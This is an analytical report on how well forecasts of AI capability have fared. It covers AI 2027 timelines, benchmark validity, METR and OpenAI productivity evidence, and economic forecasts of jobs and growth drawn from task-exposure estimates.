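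At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 become about 32, so the takeoff would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. At 75%, the takeoff would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. On these measures, the forecast overestimated the speed of progress, but by less than most other forecasters underestimated it.

Many of the qualitative predictions held up better. According to the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, agents that book travel or order food appeared in 2025 but struggled to find users, while coding agents spread quickly, as the scenario predicted. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was at most about two months.

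The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. During 2025, its forecasters came to expect slower progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

The forecasts moved again in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that would let a company replace all its human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

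These dates depend heavily on an estimate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. That is roughly right if progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. If AI accounts for only 20%, and a new training method for the rest, the figure falls to about 1.2. In August, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model assigned less than a 4% chance to a figure of 1.7 or more by November. The forecasters concluded that their model was wrong. It may well have been, but such a large surprise is also a reason to check the measurement, and Anthropic has redacted much of the evidence behind it.

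### Skills that AI doesn't have yet

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that many forecasters make the basic mistake of assuming that future AI will do what present AI does, only better and more cheaply. Erdil worked at Epoch AI when he made this argument in March 2025.

Erdil gives several examples of descriptions of AI that soon became outdated. In 2013, Frey and Osborne argued in an influential economics paper that what computers could do depended on programmers' ability to write rules for every situation. AI that learned from data then began doing tasks for which nobody could write the rules. Later that decade, the most successful models learned to make predictions from labelled examples, and a popular book described AI as "prediction machines" that would lower the cost of prediction. Chatbots and image generators soon made that description too narrow.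 Erdil thinks the term "generative AI" is now misleading people in the same way, including economists who estimate AI's effect on growth from the tasks that language models can already do.

He also reproduces a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016 to show what AI could do. It doesn't include programming, mathematics, image generation, question answering or reading comprehension. A forecaster who assumed that this list of skills would stay the same, and predicted only improvement in each, would have missed most of what people now use AI for. A school could make the same mistake if it planned for 2032 by assuming that AI will write better essays but never hold a good spoken tutorial.

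For tasks that AI already does with some competence, Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method. For tasks it can't do, he recommends starting from the task's intrinsic difficulty, judged by how much computing power the human brain needs for it, how much training data exists, and how easily a developer can check whether an attempt succeeded.

The record partly supports the idea that forecasts are more accurate once models have made some progress on a benchmark. MATH scores were below 7% in 2021, and forecasters who expected a gradual rise were badly wrong. FrontierMath was at 24% when many people made their forecasts for 2025, and the median forecast was nearly perfect. But forecasters underestimated progress on MMLU two years in a row, even though GPT-3 had already scored about 43% in 2020.

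Some of these failures come from poor extrapolation. Todd admits he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, when on the usual S-shaped curve it is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in four months. If it keeps rising in a straight line, it reaches 8% one year after the 2% score and 14% after two years. If the odds of a correct answer instead double every four months, it reaches about 14% after one year and 57% after two. Todd also set his forecasts about halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since, but progress continued on the faster trend.

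### Can the brain tell us when?

Estimates from first principles are also uncertain. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 operations a second, extended the trend in computer hardware, and predicted human-level AI in 2029. Erdil contrasts this with a 2012 extrapolation by the economist Robin Hanson, who asked experts how far AI had come in the previous 20 years and concluded that human-level AI was a century or more away. Kurzweil's prediction now looks much better than Hanson's, though 2029 is still three years away.

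Erdil's own estimate shows how much such a calculation depends on its assumptions. He estimates that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a tenth of Kurzweil's figure. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person learns everything they know by age 30 with about 10^24 operations. AI developers had passed that amount about two years before he wrote. Because human-level AI had not appeared, he infers that AI algorithms were still worse than the brain's.

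The remaining unknown is how much computing power it will take to find better algorithms. Erdil estimates that developers had probably used 10^26 to 10^30 operations so far, and he sets the upper limit at 10^45, the most that evolution could have used. Because he can't narrow this range, he treats each tenfold increase within it as equally likely to bring success. There are 15 such increases between 10^30 and 10^45, and he expects three of them by 2030, which gives a 20% chance. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, but then says the true figure should be significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for worse algorithms by using more computing power elsewhere.

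The ceiling largely determines the answer. If it were 10^36 instead of 10^45, there would be only six increases to cover, and the chance before halving would be 50%. No measurement shows which ceiling is closer to correct. The method can show that a 0% forecast would be unreasonable, but not whether a particular skill will arrive in 2028 or 2040.

Erdil's method may do better at predicting the order in which skills arrive. He expected AI to reach human level first in areas where it has plenty of data and where evolution has not made people unusually efficient. He therefore thought scientific reasoning would be easier to automate than economists supposed, and perception and movement harder. The mathematical results of 2026 fit this well, but they don't clearly favour his method, because anyone extending the steep rise in mathematics scores could have made the same prediction.

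His examples also have a selection problem. We remember programming and image generation because they arrived. A fair test would start with a list of missing abilities, written in advance, and count how many appeared on time. The 32 milestones of 2016 come close to such a list, and the forecasts for them showed no overall bias towards caution. On adversarial CIFAR-10, models' resistance to being fooled improved more slowly than forecasters expected. A skill that AI lacks may still arrive, but the record gives no reason to assume that every missing skill will arrive soon.

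### How much evidence is there?

Extending the recent trend has predicted benchmark scores about a year ahead fairly well when models could already do part of the task and the forecaster used the latest results. Taking the median of many forecasts also helps. When scores are near zero, forecasters have needed to give much wider ranges than they usually do and to allow for a real chance of a very large jump.

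Forecasting a trend's consequences is harder than extrapolating the trend itself. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they used to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons, but that nobody knows how long a horizon it would require, or whether any length would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers. That measure is closer to the outcome they care about, but it has a shorter history.

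No method has an established record of forecasting decades ahead. Experts' median dates for human-level AI have moved so much earlier in a few years that either the older or the newer forecasts must be badly wrong. In the spring 2026 panel, experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Their median date, assuming that happens, was 2050. Lifland and colleagues think something similar could well arrive before 2028.

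Past accuracy doesn't yet help us choose between conflicting forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. There are also very few graded forecasts of AI capability. Steinhardt's contest covered four benchmarks and the 2022 tournament covered four AI outcomes, but both included MATH and MMLU. The 2025 survey adds five more benchmark scores. The OECD has collected expert forecasts of AI's results on adult literacy and numeracy tests.

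The outcomes aren't independent either. If a forecaster gives each of four unrelated events a 10% chance and all four happen, the forecaster was almost certainly wrong about something, because those forecasts imply a one in 10,000 chance of all four happening. But if a single advance in training language models caused all four, the result is closer to one surprise with a 10% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030, too late to help judge forecasts about 2027.

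## Do test scores predict how well AI performs in real use?

Most of the graded forecasts in the last section were about test scores. Even if a score is forecast perfectly, the model may not do as well in an actual job. This is a question of external validity, which researchers can study directly by comparing models' scores with the results people get from using them.

### Why a score can be too high

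A model may have seen a test's answers during training. SWE-bench Verified tests models on 500 real bugs from open-source software, where the code and fixes are public. In February 2026, OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks.

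Test tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions and the necessary files, and somebody has decided in advance what counts as success. Naam calls this a selection bias in benchmarks towards "cut and dry" tasks. Epoch AI found that AI progress has sped up, but it similarly warns that the three measures showing this mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up in other kinds of work.

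Automatic scoring can miss much of what makes work useful. A program can check that a repair removes the fault, but not whether other people can understand and maintain the code. METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written repairs that had passed SWE-bench's tests. They rejected about half the repairs, for poor quality or for ignoring the project's conventions, according to the summary *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026). In a smaller check in 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real programming tasks. It passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but none of its work was ready to use without changes.

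### Why a score can be too low

Poor instructions or tools can hide a model's ability, as in Barnett and Thiergart's example of GPT-4 Turbo and software flaws. Models also fail tests for incidental reasons, such as when a website blocks automated visitors, a download times out, or the agent (a model that uses tools and takes many steps on its own) reaches the test's spending limit. At work, someone would fix the download and let the agent continue.

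Some test tasks are flawed. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct fixes. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that fixed every bug correctly, without knowing what the flawed tests required, might therefore score only about 84%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so many of the remaining failures probably had little to do with the models' ability.

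The benchmark was therefore too easy for models that had memorized the repairs and too hard for models that solved the problems in an unexpected way. We can't correct the scores by a fixed amount, because the two errors differ between models and change over time.

### Experienced programmers with and without AI

A randomised trial can measure finished work instead of a test score. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, most of them taking an hour or two. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

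*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and cleaning up its work. Surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them could overestimate it in the same way.

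This result conflicts less with METR's time horizons than it appears to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50-minute horizon is based on how long tasks take people new to a project, and on METR's own software newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes one of these developers two hours would take a newcomer 10 to 36 hours, far beyond the model's horizon. The trial is weaker evidence about beginners, or about small new projects where nobody has years of knowledge.

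METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. People no longer wanted to work without AI, a problem that will probably affect many future trials. Some developers declined to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. METR had also lowered its pay from $150 an hour to $50.

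In its February 2026 update, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR gave separate estimates for two groups:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

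Both later intervals are consistent with no effect. METR thinks the real speed-up is probably larger, because developers are likely to keep the tasks AI helps with most out of the study. It decided to change the study's design.

If we take the estimates for returning developers at face value, the ratio of time per task with AI to time without it fell by about 31%. The longest time horizon grew about sixfold over roughly the same period. Predicting a sixfold productivity gain from that growth would have been badly wrong, at least for these developers and projects.

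### Novices in a biology laboratory

By 2025, AI models had also done well on written biology tests, which raised the question of whether they could help beginners with practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. Both groups could use the internet. Access to AI made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks.

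Few people in either group completed the set, so a moderate benefit could have gone undetected. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but chance could explain the differences. The trial is therefore good evidence that those models had no large effect on those tasks, but much weaker evidence that they had no effect.

A written test can't measure whether a user has the manual skill to follow good advice, or notices when something has gone wrong and knows what to ask. A better model might help users who miss problems or don't know what to ask, by requesting a photograph or checking each step with them, but it would help less with a lack of manual skill. The gap between scores and usefulness could therefore shrink faster for some jobs than others, depending on how much of the work a model can do by itself.

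### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

Companies that build AI have another source of evidence, which is records of what happens when their own staff delegate work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, includes estimates of how often agents complete research tasks without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures:

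| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had described its method in a September report with the same main title. It used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. This exclusion probably removed many of the most open-ended requests, so even data from real work can favour tasks with a clear answer.

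Success also varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A change in what people delegate can therefore raise the average even if the agents don't improve. If a team delegated only these two kinds of work and monitoring grew from 50% to 80% of its requests, the overall success rate would rise from 52% to 68%. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks at OpenAI did change between March and October, so the doubling from 23% to 46% reflects some combination of better models and better choices about what to give them.

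An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, the agent succeeds 46% of the time, and the researcher has to do the whole task after a failure. Delegating saves time on average if explaining the task and checking the result together take less than 83 minutes (46% of three hours). If checking takes two hours, as it might with unfamiliar code, working alone is faster on average. The developers in METR's first trial may have been in that position.

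The unaided success rate also leaves out work that people and agents finish together. Over the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI's staff seem to value the agents' help. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. That choice was hypothetical, but staff behaviour also suggests that they find agents useful. OpenAI reports that fewer researchers now come to the sessions where colleagues help them troubleshoot experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

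### Tasks without an answer key

METR's November 2026 tests included work that no program can score. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, where a program can score the result. Newsroom America, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks on which models did worse. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Newsroom America's summary may be slightly too harsh, because METR's own announcement uses the phrase "borderline-useful". In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

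The first result is hard to interpret without knowing how many human-designed evaluations would satisfy the same reviewers. METR's researchers design evaluations for a living, so their standards are probably high. The second result includes a human comparison, but philosophical argument is very different from most jobs. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, so the results show a lag rather than a fixed limit.

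A plausible cause of the lag is that reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and scores are hard to produce when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Examples include choosing a research direction and deciding how to help a pupil who has lost interest in school. A model's progress in algebra may therefore be a poor guide to its progress in the less measurable parts of teaching.

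OpenAI's researchers described a similar weakness in interviews for the November report. They criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop" (low-quality AI output). They said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Is the gap a factor of 33?

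Naam uses the new company data to argue that popular forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He converts scores on the capability index ECI into 80% time horizons on METR's scale and compares these with horizons from the companies' internal records. For the same model, the ECI-based horizon is 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

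The same article reports a larger ratio when it compares OpenAI's internal figure with the best models from any company. On 1 September, those models had an index-based horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's figure must have been about 12 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

We can roughly check this with the success rates in the table above. METR's curve relating success to task length has two unknown numbers, so two success rates are enough to determine it. Treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours gives these horizons:

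| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last figure is close to Naam's 12 minutes. The calculation also supports his claim about slow growth, but only for the 80% horizon, which hardly changed. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. But the 16-minute estimate is far outside the range of two to eight hours that the data cover, and a two-point error in one success rate could change it by half. If the October success rate for the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

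**Impossible tasks.** Some of the tasks that staff delegate can't succeed, perhaps because the idea behind an experiment is wrong or because the agent lacks access to something it needs. A benchmark's designers try to remove such tasks. They limit the success rate however short the task is, which makes an 80% horizon very short. If we assume that a certain share of OpenAI's tasks were impossible and recalculate the October figure for the rest, the horizon grows quickly:

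| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon on the others |
|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 78 minutes |

If Naam's ratio of 33 uses the same 12-minute figure, the index-based horizon for OpenAI's model was about 6.6 hours. That would be five times too long even if 30% of the tasks were impossible. A share that high seems unlikely for work that researchers chose to delegate, but 15% would be unsurprising and would halve the gap.

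People choose which tasks to give AI, and they may choose harder ones as it improves. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual Codex users who had requested at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's September report describes a similar move towards longer tasks among its researchers. This shift doesn't by itself lower the success rate for tasks of a given length, but that rate could stop rising if requests of the same length also became vaguer or more difficult.

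This objection explains the slow growth better than it explains the gap itself. Researchers have little reason to delegate work they expect an agent to ruin. A random sample of their work would probably include more such work, and the agents' success rate would then be lower.

Converting ECI scores to hours adds another source of error. Naam's conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September. METR's own measurements in November imply only a little over five hours, if the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons still holds. The conversion therefore seems to overstate even METR's results about fivefold, which accounts for much of the difference between 133 and 33. This error explains less of the 33 itself, because 6.6 hours is not far from METR's figure.

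Errors in METR's human times don't explain the gap either, since ErnestScribbler put their possible effect at a factor of 2.3. But a ratio of time horizons can exaggerate a difference in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, and Naam's figure of 12 minutes falls within that range. If OpenAI's tasks follow the same pattern, a small improvement in ability could raise the internal horizon from 12 minutes to 30 and cut the ratio from 33 to 13. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects more generally that benchmark scores may show which model is better but not how many times better.

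A bigger problem than any of these may be that METR measures tasks by the time a skilled newcomer needs, while OpenAI may use the time needed by a researcher who already knows the company's code. If newcomers take at least five times as long, as METR's contractors did, a task that takes such a researcher 12 minutes would count as at least an hour on METR's scale. That would cut the gap from a factor of 33 to less than 7, and accounting for the 15% of tasks that are impossible could roughly halve it again.

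Naam's ratio is thus a strong reason not to read METR's horizons as hours of work inside a company, but it is a poor measure of how far tests exaggerate ability because plausible corrections could remove most of it. If the slow growth at 80% continued, it would matter more for forecasts because many uses need reliable results, but a few months of data from one company can't establish a trend.

Anthropic may also be ahead of the companies in Naam's data. This wouldn't affect the ratio of 33, which compares estimates for the same model, but it could affect the ratio of 133. By a different measure that Anthropic has published, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. This measure can't be converted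 into a time horizon, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat Naam's comparison for the company.

### A model's best and its most reliable

The difference between 50% and 80% horizons is part of a wider problem with single scores. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time, independently on each attempt. In five attempts, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once and a 0.2% chance of succeeding every time. Which figure matters depends on the use. One success is enough for a mathematician who has a program that checks proofs and can discard the failed attempts, but an employer running payroll needs every run to be correct.

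Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do but don't show the level it can be relied on to reach. They designed *Humanity's First Exam* around this difference. The five best models scored about 97% on single tries but averaged 85.8% under the strictest rule, which requires 16 correct answers.

That drop would be larger if the mistakes were random. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each of the 16 answers right would pass only 61% of the time. The models must therefore be answering most questions correctly every time and getting a few wrong repeatedly. GPT-5 showed the same pattern on METR's longer tasks.

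Users can work around errors more easily when the errors cluster in areas they know about. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. A school might therefore trust a model with written questions while checking everything it says about diagrams. Asking the model again would be a poor check, since it would often repeat the mistake.

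### Trying AI on real projects

Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told MIT Technology Review that METR's move towards more creative tests was welcome and that much more work was needed. He and his colleagues propose one approach in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). An open-world evaluation gives an AI agent a long, messy task in the real world. The researchers run one or a few of these tasks, rather than hundreds that are scored automatically. They then read the record of what the agent did and explain where it succeeded or failed.

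For their first example, the researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one human intervention, which they considered avoidable. The agent had to deal with accounts, forms and Apple's review process, which a programming benchmark would usually leave out. Because people were following the run, they could help the agent past an incidental obstacle and report having helped, whereas an automatic test would have recorded a failure.

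Anthropic has run similar experiments. In *Project Vend* (2025), Claude managed a small shop in the company's office for about a month and lost money, partly because it sold goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. An arithmetic test would not have revealed this, since the prices were easy to calculate. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. It could build the Linux operating system, but it relied on an existing compiler for one step and produced inefficient code. A single pass or fail mark would not have shown both what the agents achieved and where their compiler fell short.

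The main weakness of these evaluations is their small number. An agent that succeeds on its only attempt might still have a success rate of only 5%. The tasks are expensive to repeat, and websites and review rules change, so two models rarely face the same conditions. Researchers also choose which projects to try and which results to publish, and companies have an interest in publicising the impressive ones.

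Open-world evaluations are therefore better for finding out early that AI can do a task than for measuring how often it succeeds or how fast it is improving. A school authority could learn a good deal by giving an agent one real project, such as preparing a term's timetable for a single school, and reading the record of its work. The authority would still need a trial with a comparison group to find out whether the agent saves time across a hundred schools.

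## How are forecasts of jobs and growth drawn from AI capability, and how have they fared?

Economists who forecast employment or growth from AI's abilities usually start with exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, as judged by human or AI raters. But AI can save workers time on a task without changing how many workers an employer needs.

### From a list of tasks to a share of jobs

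The best-known early estimate comes from Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper *The Future of Employment*. They worked with machine-learning researchers to judge whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They trained a statistical model on those 70 judgments, together with official ratings of how much each occupation depends on abilities such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model estimated a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne classed occupations above 70% as high risk, and these employed 47% of American workers.

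Frey and Osborne's 47% is an estimate of the share of jobs that computers could do, perhaps within a decade or two, not the share that employers would automate. Many readers took it as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. Thirteen years later, American unemployment is 4.0% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*), which counts heavily against that reading. The paper's own claim is harder to check because it has no firm date and concerns only what is technically possible.

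Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated tasks instead of whole occupations. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the tasks from O\*NET, an American database of what people do at work. It lists 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations.
2. Ask whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes, with no loss of quality. The label is E1 if the model could do so alone, E2 if it would need extra software built around it, and E0 if neither would be enough. People and GPT-4 each did the rating.
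3. Average the labels to get a score for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of minor ones.
4. Add up the workers in occupations whose scores pass a threshold, such as 50%.

The result depends on how much an E2 label counts. Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks, two labeled E1, four E2 and four E0. For each of three rules, the table shows this job's score and the share of American workers who have about half or more of their tasks exposed.

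| Rule | Score of the invented job | Workers with half their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Count E1 only | 20% | 3% |
| Count each E2 task as half | 40% | 19% |
| Count E1 and E2 fully | 60% | 49% |

So the same ratings put either 3% or 49% of workers in highly exposed jobs, depending on what software the forecaster expects others to build. The most often quoted figures use the middle rule, under which 80% of workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% have at least half.

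The ratings are less reliable than they look. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on 81% of the labels for direct exposure (E1), but each gave that label to only about 15% of tasks. Two raters assigning it at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.22, though it rose to 0.65 when E2 tasks counted fully.

Frey and Osborne had found that better-paid and better-educated workers were safer. Eloundou and colleagues found that higher-paid jobs tended to be more exposed, and that programming and writing skills were associated with high exposure. The jobs had not changed much in the ten years between the studies, but the raters had a different kind of AI in mind.

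### What exposure leaves out

An exposure score doesn't show whether AI will help a worker or replace one. If AI halves the time for every task in a job, an employer could keep half the staff, or keep everyone and produce twice as much. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own measure, and they don't predict when employers will adopt AI.

The raters also knew a lot about language models but not much about most of the jobs. The paper notes that barbers scored reasonably high because the method doesn't weight tasks by their importance to the occupation. A barber may well halve the time spent on bookings and advertising, but someone still has to cut the hair. The paper also concedes that the analysis fails more fundamentally if competent work depends on things that no task list records, such as knowing which customer is about to complain.

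Exposure is therefore more useful for sorting jobs than for predicting what will happen to them. Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from testing whether employment diverges between more and less exposed occupations.

### Acemoglu's estimate of growth

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu used exposure to forecast productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. His formula is short:

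productivity gain = share of the economy affected × average cost saving

Erdil explains where the inputs came from. About 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, were exposed to language models according to Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. A study of computer vision found that 23% of exposed tasks would be worth automating at current costs. Experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs by about 30% on the tasks it affected, and labour made up about half the cost of those tasks, so their total cost fell by about 15%. Multiplying 20% by 23% by 15% gives 0.7% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year.

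The multiplication is sound, but each input describes the AI of about 2023. The table changes one input at a time, and the higher values are invented.

| Tasks exposed | Worth automating | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 23% | 15% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 15% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 7.5% |

With half of all tasks exposed and half of those worth automating, the gain is more than five times Acemoglu's. The first and third rows assume the same economy and differ only in what AI can do and at what cost. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) used the same framework with newer input estimates and projected a gain of 1.5% by 2035, about double Acemoglu's figure.

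Erdil accepts 0.7% as a reasonable estimate for "LLMs, but better", but objects that most of AI's future economic gains will come from tasks it couldn't do at all in 2024. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on LessWrong, also questions the inputs and argues that the calculation leaves out other ways AI could raise output.

Acemoglu could reply that his forecast covers only ten years, so an ability that arrives in year seven has just three years to spread before the forecast ends. There are also no measurements of what AI will save on tasks it can't yet do, so anyone who raises the inputs has to choose the values by hand, as in the table. Even with raised inputs, the third row is only 3.8% over a decade. A forecaster has to assume large savings as well as broad abilities for this formula to predict a transformed economy.

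Erdil seems right about the inputs, since the models of 2026 do many things that the raters of 2023 thought AI couldn't do. But his argument supports a wide range of higher estimates without showing which is correct. Goldman Sachs assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity in rich countries by 15%, about 21 times Acemoglu's figure. The formula gives 15% if AI affects half the economy and cuts costs there by 30%.

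Growth figures can't yet settle this. The political writer Richard Hanania points out that the world economy grew by 2.9% a year from 2023 to 2025, against 3.2% from 2010 to 2019. That rules out a large early acceleration, but an extra 0.07% a year wouldn't show up in such data, nor would a much bigger effect that has only just begun.

### Why effects need not rise in step with ability

By late 2026, 25.0% of American business establishments used AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that this was 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier. But an office where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has reorganised all its work. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that most adopters use AI in only one or two parts of the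 business, or only now and then.

Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think people confuse a product's release with its diffusion. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that the 100 million users ChatGPT gained in two months, usually cited as evidence that AI spreads fast, were curious early users, and that the number had apparently only doubled a year later. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Use of these models rose dramatically after OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, which suggests that some obstacles to diffusion are just bad product design that companies can fix quickly.

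Other barriers to adoption are harder to remove. A doctor who relies on a wrong AI diagnosis can still face a malpractice claim, so somebody has to take the time to check the answer. Harmful errors also slow adoption where there is no regulator. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published debate with Cotra, Narayanan notes that AI tools that write research reports are more useful than agents that shop, because a poor paragraph does less harm than a wrong purchase. Price also limits adoption. Acemoglu's 23% is an estimate of the share of exposed tasks that would be profitable to automate, and people keep doing the other 77% even though a machine could do them.

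Faster work may also fail to produce anything that people value. Narayanan and Kapoor give legal services as an example of an arms race. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, the lawyers are more productive but their clients are no better off.

Even where AI raises output per worker, employment depends on demand. Suppose AI lets each worker in a trade produce 50% more, and the price falls. If customers buy 20% more, the trade needs only 80% as many workers (1.2 divided by 1.5). If they buy 80% more, it needs 20% more workers. Economists call the second case the Jevons paradox, after a Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Forecasters can't determine from an exposure score which case applies.

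New tasks can also absorb workers. Narayanan says that checking and supervision grow as the rest of the work shrinks. Software is a good place to look for this because coding agents are among the most capable AI products. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) predict that AI will not replace these workers. The data so far support their claim that it hasn't done so yet. SIEPR reports that employment in coding-heavy occupations is still growing, though more slowly, and that advertisements for software developers have grown faster over the past year than those for other jobs.

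### Would stronger AI remove these limits?

A Carnegie Endowment paper divides the debate into camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labour within about a decade, while the "patient", including Narayanan and Kapoor, expect changes over several decades. The "excited" expect AI to create more opportunities for workers than it destroys.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity. They expect its effects to be profound but slow, because most of the limits lie outside the AI. For example, American air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though everyone involved knows the delay is harmful, and a better AI model would not have fixed that. They therefore say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis.

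In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate. But he mostly got the direction of its social effects wrong, as he has conceded.

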